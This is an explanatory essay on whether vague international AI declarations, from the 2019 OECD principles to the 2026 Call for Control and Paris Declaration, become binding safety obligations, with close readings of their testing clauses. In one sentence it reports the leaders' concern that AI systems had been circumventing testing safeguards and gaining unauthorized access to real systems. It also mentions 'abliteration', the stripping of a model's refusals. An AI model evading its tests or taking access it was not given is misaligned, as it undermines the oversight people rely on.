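# How vague international AI declarations become binding safety obligations

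## What are these declarations, and what would count as their becoming binding?

International AI declarations are written statements in which governments, and sometimes companies, set out how people should build, test and use artificial intelligence. The first one between governments came in May 2019 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states that writes common economic standards. The G20 and G7 groups of large economies, the UN agency UNESCO and a series of international AI summits have since added their own. Nearly all of these texts are voluntary, so a government that ignores one may face awkward questions from other signatories but breaks no law.

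The early texts covered AI in general. Several later ones concentrate on frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) and on model evaluation (testing what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold). On 21 September 2026, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing". The call did not make testing a legal requirement, and it gave no authority the power to stop a developer from releasing an untested model. Similar wording sometimes appears later in a statute. We then have to determine whether the statute binds anyone and whether the declaration contributed to it.

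### Soft law and hard law

Soft law is a written norm that states or companies endorse without being legally bound by it, while hard law is legally binding and breaching it has legal consequences. The OECD's 2019 text is soft law. *AI Watch*, JD Supra's tracker of AI regulation, describes OECD recommendations as political commitments that the governments behind them are expected to try to carry out. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is hard law. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) explains that the EU passed it as a regulation, which needs no further national legislation and binds everyone operating in the EU's single market, including private companies. Most international law addresses only governments, so even a treaty in force tends to reach AI companies through what the ratifying states do domestically.

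Scholars draw the line between soft and hard law in different places. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* uses roughly the definition above. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, extends "soft law" to any mechanism that steers AI toward ethical ends, including insurance requirements and laboratory practices. Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) reserves "hard" for obligations that are legally binding, precise and backed by a third party with suitable authority, so a treaty full of vague promises counts as soft law. That usage is reasonable, but it is a poor fit for asking whether vague wording can become hard law, because it comes close to answering no by definition. It is cleaner to use "hard" to mean legally binding and to measure vagueness separately.

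### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides the standard scales for assessing international norms. It has three dimensions, and norms vary by degree on each.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. It is highest for unconditional duties in texts whose parties clearly meant to be bound, and lowest for texts whose parties expressly deny that intention. Recommendations and guidelines are near the lowest level, while the AI Act ranks high.

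Precision is the extent to which a rule makes clear what somebody must do, and in what circumstances. If a rule is very imprecise, nobody can tell whether a given piece of conduct complies. One commitment in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, is almost that imprecise. In Government.nl's copy, frontier developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that admits no outside evaluator could say that none was appropriate, and it would be hard to prove it wrong from the text alone.

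Delegation is the extent to which the parties authorize a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. The signatories of the Call for Control want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Creating such an institution would be delegation, but exploring the idea is not.

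The three dimensions vary independently. Bodansky's study of the 2015 climate treaty, *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, points out that legally binding norms can be very vague and non-legal ones quite precise. Abbott and colleagues give examples of both. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its parties, yet its article on disarmament requires them only "to pursue negotiations in good faith". The founding articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Agenda 21, the development plan that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, contains highly detailed norms on many subjects, but its drafters clearly meant them to be non-binding. Technical standards for AI can also be detailed without being binding. Pasqua counts ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems, as soft law, although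 it sets out specific technical and organisational measures.

A precise rule can change behavior less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues note that drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour will not slow down for a 55-mile-an-hour limit, but a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40. By the same logic, a law that listed exactly the tests every frontier developer already runs would be clear but would not change what developers do.

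The effect of vague wording also depends on who interprets it. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without defining the phrase, and American courts and agencies then built up increasingly precise precedent on what it covers. Most international norms have no such court behind them, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors an imprecise norm is supposed to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves. So the words "adequate testing" could mean almost anything in a declaration, even if they could become demanding in a statute with a strong regulator.

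### The main texts, 2019 to 2026

The table below lists the main international texts in order. Four of them come from the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The G7's Hiroshima code is a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, named after the negotiating process the G7 launched under Japan's presidency. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only treaty on the list.

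| Date | Text | Signatories or endorsers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI (the OECD principles) | 38 OECD members and 8 other states | Non-binding |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 leaders | Non-binding |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 193 countries | Non-binding |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 leaders | Non-binding |
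| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Non-binding |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at launch | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 18 countries and the EU | Treaty, with no ratifications as of March 2026 |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Non-binding |
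| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | More than 80 countries and international organisations | Non-binding |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission president at launch | Non-binding |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 governments and 9 companies in the Dutch copy | Non-binding |

The counts for the OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe texts come from Golpayegani and colleagues. The counts for the newest texts are still changing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries supported the Call for Control by 22 September.

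The Paris Declaration is messier because its official copies differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society signatories, and notes that the list remains open. Only the Dutch copy lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and only the Canadian copy lists the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the host government's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. Anyone who later wants to trace a statutory verification duty back to Paris will need to find out which copy the drafters used.

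### Five stages, and two other outcomes

Hardening is the process by which a soft-law norm gains legal force, precise content or an enforcer. Since a single declaration may contain dozens of promises with quite different fates, it makes sense to follow individual phrases. A phrase can reach five stages:

1. Stated: governments or companies endorse a text that contains it.
2. Cited: a later official document refers to the phrase, or to the text it comes from. The Paris Declaration's signatories did this when they named the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control as groundwork, though they cited the texts as wholes and singled out no phrase.
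3. Operationalized: somebody turns the phrase into procedures, thresholds, deadlines or forms that a person could actually carry out.
4. Legally required: a statute, regulation or other binding instrument imposes the duty on somebody.
5. Enforced: a court or authority uses the duty against somebody who failed to meet it.

A phrase becomes binding when it reaches the fourth stage, but the stages don't have to happen in order. A company can operationalize a pledge in its internal policy when no law requires it to, and a parliament can enact a still-vague phrase and leave a regulator to work out the procedures later.

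A norm can also be binding without being enforced, or enforced without being binding, so the last two stages are separate. Bodansky stresses that a norm made through a recognised law-making process is binding whether or not any sanction exists for breaking it, and that many international agreements have little enforcement behind them. Conversely, an American statute called the Pelly Amendment lets the United States impose trade sanctions on a country that undermines an international conservation programme, even if that country has violated no law. The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. That complaint was about enforcement, but the declaration also falls short of the fourth stage because it isn't binding, and a binding version could still lack enforcement.

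A phrase can also be dropped or reversed at any point. It is dropped when later texts on the same subject leave it out, and reversed when a later authority repeals the duty or adopts a contrary rule. The next negotiators can restore a dropped phrase fairly easily. Reversal is worse for the phrase's supporters because they may first have to remove the contrary rule.

### Telling influence from coincidence

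When a phrase from a declaration appears in a law, the law's drafters may have taken it from the declaration. Both sets of drafters may also have read the same third document, or used the same words because they were worried about the same technology. People who claim that a declaration influenced a law often overlook these alternatives. Pasqua, for instance, supports a claim about the OECD principles' reach by citing an OECD database of more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives, in over 80 countries, "aligned" with them. But an aligned policy is only one that resembles the principles, and a country that had never heard of the OECD could write one by favouring transparency and safety.

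An express citation is the easiest evidence to check. It shows that the drafters knew the earlier text, or at least wanted readers to think they did. But officials also cite declarations out of courtesy or to lend weight to decisions they had already made.

Copied wording can be stronger evidence if the wording is unusual. A common word like "transparency" in a law doesn't show that the law drew on a declaration. But the Paris Declaration's signatories single out "abliteration", an informal technical term for removing a model's trained refusals. If that word appeared in a statute in 2027, the declaration would be an obvious possible source, as would any technical paper the legislators' advisers had been reading.

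Drafters' testimony is closer to what actually happened, though drafters may overstate their own importance. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the G20 drew its June 2019 principles from the OECD text of the month before. The OECD has an interest in saying so, but the two texts are a few weeks apart and the note names a specific derivation, so this is about as good as such evidence gets. The statement in *AI Watch* that the OECD principles "contribute to" the G7's Hiroshima process is less specific, since it could describe anything from copied paragraphs to a general influence.

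Timing is mostly useful for ruling out influence, because a law whose text was final before the declaration existed cannot have taken anything from it. If the text was finalized later, influence is possible, but the timing alone is very little evidence of it.

The hardest thing to judge is what would probably have happened anyway. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that the causal effects of even binding legal rules are considerably difficult to identify, since states also comply out of concern for reciprocity and reputation. The problem is at least as bad for soft law. The leaders behind the Call for Control explained that AI systems had recently been circumventing testing safeguards and gaining unauthorized access to real systems. A parliament alarmed by the same incidents might well pass a testing law without having read the call. The best available check is to compare whether similar countries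 that did not sign acted at the same time, and whether earlier drafts of the law already contained the duty.

Pasqua's main example combines these kinds of evidence. He argues that the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights can be traced to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. The themes match, and the timing fits, since the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The Act's preamble also mentions the guidelines by name, so it is hard to deny that they had some influence. But we can't tell from shared themes how different the Act would have been without the guidelines.

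In an invented example, thirty governments sign a declaration in March 2027 that developers "should test powerful models for hazardous skills before release". The phrase is now stated. In May, the technology ministry of Norvia, one of the signatories, quotes the sentence in its national AI strategy, so it is cited. That autumn, Norvia's regulator publishes guidance that lists specific tests and says developers should submit the results on a form 30 days before release. The phrase is now operationalized, though developers may still ignore it. In 2028, parliament makes the form compulsory and sets a fine for failing to comply, so the duty is legally required. In 2029, the regulator fines a company that sent the form on the day of release, and the duty is enforced. If Norvia's ministry and the next summit had both left the sentence out of their later texts, and nobody else had taken it up, it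 would have been dropped. If a new government repealed the law and forbade the regulator to ask for test results, that would be a reversal.

On this evidence, the declaration supplied two words of Norvia's law, the odd phrase "hazardous skills", and Norvia would probably have had its testing duty without it. The law's explanatory notes do cite the declaration, and the official who drafted the bill told a committee that she worked with it open in front of her. But a journalist obtained a draft from January 2027, two months before the summit, which already included the 30-day form and the fine but used the phrase "dangerous features". A neighbouring country that never signed the declaration also passed nearly the same law, after the same accident with the same model. If the January draft had contained only a data-protection audit, and the neighbour had passed no such law, the citation and the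 shared phrase would support a much larger claim about the declaration's influence.

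## Why do negotiators leave AI texts vague, and what does the wording leave open?

Norvia's lawmakers inherited the phrase "hazardous skills" from a declaration whose negotiators never defined it. Real negotiators also leave words undefined, for at least four reasons: the parties disagree, the science is unsettled, governments want to keep their discretion, or a deadline is close. So not all vagueness is deliberate ambiguity, which is wording that negotiators leave open on purpose so that parties who disagree can sign the same text. The distinction matters because different causes need different remedies. More research can sharpen a phrase that scientists couldn't yet make precise, but it won't help if one government rejects the duty altogether.

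### Four reasons for vagueness

Klabbers (2025) argues in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* that the parties to a complicated treaty usually still disagree when they sign it, and that much of treaty law consists of techniques for managing the disagreement. In his view, the common idea among international lawyers that a treaty is a meeting of minds suits only simple bargains, such as a sale between states. He borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Samantha Besson between disagreements over interests and disagreements over principles. Parties can often compromise on interests, so two governments that disagree about who should pay for testing can share the cost. Compromise is much harder between a government that wants international limits on frontier AI and one that thinks such limits are wrong in themselves. Those two governments may sign only if each can interpret the wording in its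 own way.

Governments disagree about AI at that level. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States saw no need for global controls, while China did not oppose international oversight within the UN. A Wall Street Journal story, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), quoted Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on the American president's view: "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." That is a critic's paraphrase, but the position would be hard to reconcile with shared limits. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing divide between them.

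Governments may also leave a text vague because they have no position yet. Klabbers notes that representatives often arrive with unclear instructions, contradictory ones or none. A vague phrase can therefore result from indecision, and readers can't distinguish this from a compromise by the wording alone.

Unsettled science is a better excuse for vagueness. The signatories of the Paris Declaration agree to concentrate on several risks, among them cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. They don't specify how to test for any of them, and they ask for evaluation tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". A test written into the declaration might have become outdated before any regulator used it. But this only justifies leaving the method open. A legislature can require a crash test before a car goes on sale and let engineers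 update the dummy. Similarly, nobody needs better science to decide whether a developer must test before release, who may check the results or when the report is due. Where those points are vague too, the vagueness probably has another cause.

Governments also like to avoid firm commitments, even to friendly countries. Three days after both signed the Paris Declaration, Britain and Norway issued a statement on working together on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), their ministers "committed to explore collaboration" in several "potential areas". One of these is for Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, to share best practices on testing. All of it depends on each side's "laws, policies and available resources". The statement shows no sign of disagreement over testing, so disagreement probably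 doesn't explain the hedging. More likely, neither government wanted to commit next year's budget in advance.

As with the Sherman Act, the freedom such a clause preserves depends on who interprets it. Klabbers gives an example from the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy trade and investment. Signatories had to apply it provisionally before it entered into force, unless doing so was "inconsistent with its constitution, laws, or regulations". On a narrow reading, a state is exempt only if its law forbids provisional application itself. On a broad reading, any conflicting tax or environmental rule takes priority over the treaty, so a state could avoid nearly all its obligations. Arbitrators in a case against Georgia chose the narrow reading. The Dutch Supreme Court reached much the same result in 2021, in litigation over the oil company Yukos, after earlier stages of the case had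 produced different readings. AI declarations, unlike the treaty, do not provide for arbitrators to settle such questions.

Lack of time may also explain the vague wording. On 16 September 2026, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that Støre was in close contact with foreign colleagues and ready to discuss AI at the UN General Assembly. An Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had publicly warned about the pace of development the week before. Støre said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. He recruited at least one leader by text message. According to Zeff and colleagues, Canada's Mark Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." The Call for Control was out by Monday 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council met on AI. The leaders had enough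 time to back a direction but hardly enough to design an international institution, which may be why they only asked UN members to "explore" one.

The Paris Declaration had a deadline too, since Macron's meeting fell on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Its signatories refer to what "today's discussions" had highlighted, and the Élysée posted the text the same evening, so the drafters either worked very fast or knew the areas of consensus beforehand. But haste doesn't always produce flexible wording. The hurried Call contains the phrase "mandatory pre-deployment testing", which is firmer than anything the Paris text says about testing before release.

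### The drafting devices

A firm term states exactly what somebody must do, while a flexible term leaves the duty vague, optional or qualified. Negotiators can make a term flexible in several ways, and they often combine these in one sentence.

- They leave terms undefined. The leaders behind the Call want evaluators to have "sufficient access" to models, but they don't indicate how much is sufficient or who decides. Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration contains a definition of "frontier models" either, so a developer can dispute whether its model is one.
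- They add qualifiers. The Paris developers' pledge on outside evaluation has "as appropriate", and the British and Norwegian ministers used "available resources".
- They choose verbs of ambition. The Paris signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with serious AI incidents. They could keep that promise by exploring the question for an afternoon and deciding that it wouldn't.
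- They write sentences with no responsible actor. Computer Weekly quotes a passage of the Bletchley Declaration in which a long series of concerns, from human rights to data protection, "needs to be addressed". Ministers, companies and universities can each wait for one of the others to start.
- They offer lists of options. BusinessLIVE (2023) quotes Bletchley's agenda as including "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" and public research capability, with no minimum for any of them. The Paris signatories plan a shared public repository that "could encompass" testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. It could also encompass one PDF.

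These devices make a promise less precise. Negotiators can also directly make it less legally binding, as the British and Norwegian ministers did by adding that their statement creates no "rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

Vague wording can be in good faith. "As appropriate", for example, can spare a developer from running biological-weapons tests on a model that only forecasts the weather. But a developer that doesn't want to test any of its models can use the same phrase to justify skipping the tests.

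### The Call for Control

Reports differ on how many countries backed the Call at launch, but the signature list resolves most of the confusion. The copy published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, including two from Finland (the president and the prime minister) and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries, three of which (Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates) signed through their foreign ministers. The office's Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the same count. Stanciuc's figure of 21, published a day later, may include a new signatory or count Finland twice.

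The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not join. Their reasons probably differed, and some may not have found the wording too strong. Stanciuc noted that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, which suggests a rival plan more than an objection. France's absence, which Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put in its headline, is harder to explain, because President Emmanuel Macron had been discussing AI regulation with Carney at around the time Carney joined, and his government had urged the Security Council to take up AI.

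In the Call, the leaders ask companies "to develop transparent safety protocols" that should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". Read literally, this means that each company makes the testing mandatory for itself. A developer whose internal policy required its staff to test each model before release, and which let in some outside evaluators, could claim to have done what the leaders asked. The next item, addressed to governments, covers common standards, incident reports and access to expertise, but contains no promise of a testing law. The leaders may well have meant that states should impose the tests, and many readers will take it that way, but a company's lawyers could cite the literal text to argue otherwise.

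The sentence also leaves open whether "pre-deployment" means before the public gets the model or before the developer's own employees start relying on it. The leaders do not specify what should follow a bad result, so a company could run every test, discover that its model gives amateurs real help with a weapon, and release it anyway without violating the testing clause.

The proposal for an international institution leaves a similar gap. One of its jobs would be to convene states when models cross "capability thresholds", but the leaders name no thresholds and assign nobody to choose them. Until someone sets the thresholds, no capability would trigger a meeting.

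### The Paris Declaration, word by word

Seven weeks later, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The copy of the resulting declaration on the Dutch government's website, Government.nl, lists nine governments. Five of them had backed the Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other four were France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The list omits 15 of the Call's original 20 countries, including Germany, Singapore and Spain.

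The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian Prime Minister's list of civil-society signatories includes LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc. India is also missing from the Dutch and Canadian lists.

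The toughest-sounding clause on testing promises "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". "Strict" describes how closely the standards are to be followed, but national authorities decide what the standards contain, so the promise means different things in different countries. Developers have nothing to comply with where the authorities have not established or recognized any standards, and the promise adds little where the authorities have imposed binding ones, because developers already had to obey them.

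The clause adds the most where an authority has recognized a voluntary standard that a developer could otherwise have ignored. Even then, much depends on which standard the authority recognizes. It might choose a demanding technical standard, or it might choose the developer's own frontier safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at set thresholds. In the second case, the company has promised only to comply strictly with its own policy. The clause also leaves open which country's authority counts when a developer is based in one country and sells its model in many others.

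The second half of the same sentence is stricter. It puts compliance under the authorities' oversight and adds "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", without the qualifier "as appropriate". The subject is "we", which on an ordinary reading includes the companies as well as the governments.

Later in the text, the frontier developers make their own, much looser pledge to "support" the evaluation of models by "qualified independent evaluators". Supporting an evaluation could mean handing over a model with its safeguards switched off for a month of tests, or just answering emails. The pledge leaves open which models it covers, who decides whether an evaluator is qualified, and whether the evaluation should come before release. It also carries the familiar qualifiers, ending with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

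The words "consistent with existing practices" matter most in that phrase because they make current conduct the standard. If the practices in question are the developer's own, a company that has never admitted an outside evaluator can carry on as before. "As appropriate" at least leaves room for a challenge, since an outsider can insist that a particular evaluation was appropriate and press the developer to explain why it refused.

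The wording also fits a more charitable reading. Some developers may have contracts with evaluators or agreements with government institutes, and they may only have wanted to make sure that a declaration didn't override them.

In the general clause, the signatories jointly promise independent evaluation without qualification, but the developers' clause requires it only when appropriate. Lawyers usually let a specific provision prevail over a general one, which would favour the developers. A government could answer that the specific pledge sets only a minimum for developers and leaves the joint promise intact. There is no judge to decide between these readings, so each signatory can keep citing the clause it prefers.

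The same developers accepted much firmer wording on a related subject, shutting down their models. They commit to build fail-safe mechanisms that can do this, "including during training and internal use", without the qualifier "as appropriate". The pledge covers only operations "within their control", so it excludes copies of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) running on other people's computers. But it is specific enough that an engineer could check whether a developer had kept it.

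On internal testing, the developers "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" several practices, including rigorous red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. "Must" and "mandate" are firm words, but the developers have only recognized the importance of requiring these practices.

Several signatories could claim to honour the declaration without doing anything new:

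| Pledge | Who could claim to keep it while changing nothing |
|---|---|
| Strict compliance with established or recognized standards | A government that has established or recognized none, and developers that answer only to that government |
| Support for independent evaluation | A developer that admits outside evaluators on its own terms, or one that admits nobody and considers this appropriate |
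| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | A developer that already publishes them, or one that avoids learning about further risks |
| Publication of "non-sensitive findings" from evaluations | A signatory that runs no evaluations, or one that treats all its results as sensitive |
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | Everyone for the time being, since the pledge has no date |
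| Shutdown mechanisms | A developer that can already halt every model it runs |

Changing nothing isn't always a failure, since a developer in this table may already give outsiders deep access and publish their findings. The problem is that its laxest competitor could sign the same sentence just as comfortably. As Stanciuc pointed out, the signatories also set no shared risk limits, so no test result would oblige any of them to hold a model back.

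A few signatories would have to act, though. A developer would be breaking a fairly clear promise if it kept quiet about known risks or had no means of stopping a training run. A developer whose national authority had endorsed a demanding voluntary standard would also find it awkward to ignore that standard after 9 November.

### Breadth and precision

The Call had 20 countries behind it and contains the word "mandatory", while the Paris Declaration had nine and contains neither "mandatory" nor "pre-deployment". On a simple count of countries, this goes against the idea that texts become vaguer as more countries sign because negotiators loosen the wording to meet each new signatory's objection.

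The contrast fits who signed each text better than how many signed. The leaders who signed the Call were telling companies what to do, and no company signed. In Paris, the developers who would have to open their models to evaluators signed the text themselves, and the clause about those evaluators ended up with three qualifications. People are generally firmer about other people's duties than about their own. On this view, it was easy for 20 governments to write "mandatory", and the Paris developers' weaker pledge may be worth more because they are the ones who could carry it out.

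That explanation is plausible, but comparing two texts can't establish it, because they also differ in host, length, time available, governments involved and whether the text is a request or a promise. The final wording doesn't show who asked for the qualifiers. A company may have insisted on them, but so may a government protecting its own developers, or a drafter may have added them in a failed attempt to get a signature by winning over Bessent. The shutdown pledge also fits the explanation poorly, because the same companies signed it without getting an "as appropriate", and perhaps without asking for one.

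Drafts of the Paris Declaration from before and after the companies joined would be better evidence. If "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices" first appeared after they joined, the case against the companies would be much stronger. If the phrase was already in the French government's first draft, the explanation would have to start with the French government.

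## How did the OECD principles and the G7 code enter law?

Earlier drafts of the OECD's definition of an AI system are easier to find. The OECD adopted the definition in May 2019 and revised it in November 2023. European lawmakers and the Council of Europe's treaty negotiators published their own versions in the same years, so we can compare them to see which words appeared first, and where.

### One definition, several drafts

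In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that works toward "human-defined objectives" by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings, real or virtual. That fits a loan-scoring program, because its designers decide what it should predict. It fits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot mostly produces text and nobody writes down all the objectives it picks up in training. In 2023, the OECD changed "human-defined" objectives to "explicit or implicit" ones, added "content" to the list of outputs, and specified that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

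| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Environments | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "real or virtual" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, April 2021 | "human-defined" | The same, plus content | Those the systems "interact with" | No mention |
| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
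| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | The same, plus content | "physical or virtual" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | The same, plus content | "physical or virtual" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Council of Europe Convention, Article 2, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | The same, plus content | "physical or virtual" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |

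The treaty negotiators copied the OECD's 2023 definition almost word for word. In the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, they only changed "can" to "may" in the clause on outputs influencing environments, spelled out "artificial intelligence" and dropped a comma. In the explanatory report issued with the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) describes the definition as "drawn from the latest revised definition adopted by the OECD". The copied wording, the drafters' own account and the consistent dates make this a very clear case of influence.

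The EU's version mixes the OECD's 2019 and 2023 texts. The Act shares the 2023 language about inferring outputs from inputs, but it also contains "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase from 2019 that the OECD dropped in 2023. EU lawmakers also moved this phrase into the definition itself, whereas the OECD had put it in a separate sentence about AI systems in general. So a company could argue that software with no autonomy falls outside the law. It couldn't make the same argument about software that stops learning after release, because under the Act a system only "may" exhibit adaptiveness.

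The OECD and the European Union probably influenced each other. The Commission's 2021 proposal included "content" more than two years before the OECD added the word. Parliament used "explicit or implicit" and "physical or virtual" in June 2023, five months before the OECD adopted them. The OECD's background note gives "alignment with other international processes" as one reason for replacing "real" with "physical", but doesn't name the processes. Parliament may have been working from an early OECD draft, or the OECD may have borrowed from Parliament. Either way, the OECD's website oversimplifies the exchange when it says the European Union uses "the OECD's definition".

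### The safety principle

The OECD's principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, entered law much less directly than its definition of an AI system. Under the 2019 wording, AI systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and should "not pose unreasonable safety risk". To that end, developers and others who run AI systems should keep records that make a system's results traceable, and should manage risks at each phase of its life.

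The principle contained no duty to test. Elsewhere, the 2019 text recommends that governments consider controlled environments where AI systems "can be tested, and scaled-up, as appropriate", but the aim was to help new products move from the laboratory to the market more quickly. The principle also did not define "unreasonable". The commentary in OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* refers to consumer-protection law, which already identifies unreasonable safety risks, and leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI.

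The OECD did not add a testing duty when it revised the principles in May 2024. It moved the passages on traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability, and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The revised text still mentions testing in the recommendation on controlled environments and in a description of the phases an AI system typically goes through, but neither passage gives developers a duty to test their systems.

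The principle's wording is easiest to recognise in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which G7 leaders welcomed on 30 October 2023. The code expressly builds on the OECD principles. Under it, developers should ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks" and should "enable traceability, in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions", which is nearly the OECD's 2019 phrase. The G7 put these words in a passage on testing, and so supplied the practical step that the OECD had left out.

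The link to the AI Act is weaker. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which resembles principle 1.4. However, the Act's preamble names the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, which came out about six weeks before the OECD text and have their own principle of "technical robustness and safety". The Act would probably have had an article on robustness even without the OECD principles.

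The Council of Europe treaty goes further than the OECD, at least on paper. Under Article 16, each party's measures on AI risk must "require, where appropriate, testing of artificial intelligence systems" before first use and after significant changes. That is international hard law on testing before release, or will be once the treaty is in force. But the parties have several ways to limit it:

- They decide when testing is appropriate.
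- They need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside it altogether.
- The treaty generally excludes research on systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies, a party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

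The last option is the widest. According to the explanatory report, it doesn't necessarily require new legislation, and a party may use "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore try to meet a binding obligation by pointing to a voluntary code. The report also suggests that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. However, the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

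### Why negotiators copy definitions more readily than duties

The treaty's definition and testing clause allow a fairly clean comparison, because the same negotiators wrote both and had similar material for each. The explanatory report lists the OECD principles and the Hiroshima code among the documents they took into account, and the Bletchley Declaration among those that inspired them. They copied the OECD's definition almost exactly, but wrote their own testing clause and qualified it with "where appropriate".

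One reason is that everyone gains from using the same definition, and this matters more than its exact wording. If Norway and Japan define AI differently, a company selling in both countries has to work out twice whether its product counts as AI. The explanatory report gives international co-operation and harmonised terminology as reasons for choosing the OECD's text.

A shared testing duty would help companies in the same way, but someone also has to pay for the tests, judge the results and perhaps delay a profitable release. Governments can adopt the same definition of AI without agreeing on any of this.

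International text also enters law more easily when drafters can copy it. The OECD had a finished sentence that they could paste into a statute. But Principle 1.4 specified no test, no deadline and no one to receive the results, so a legislator who wanted a testing duty had to write most of it from scratch.

The wording of a definition matters more once duties depend on it, because it determines who has to comply. That may be why the EU reworked the OECD's definition while the treaty negotiators barely changed it. A badly placed word in the AI Act could bring thousands of ordinary programs under regulation. The same mistake would matter less in the treaty, since each party chooses its own measures and may specify the definition further in domestic law.

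### Where the treaty stands

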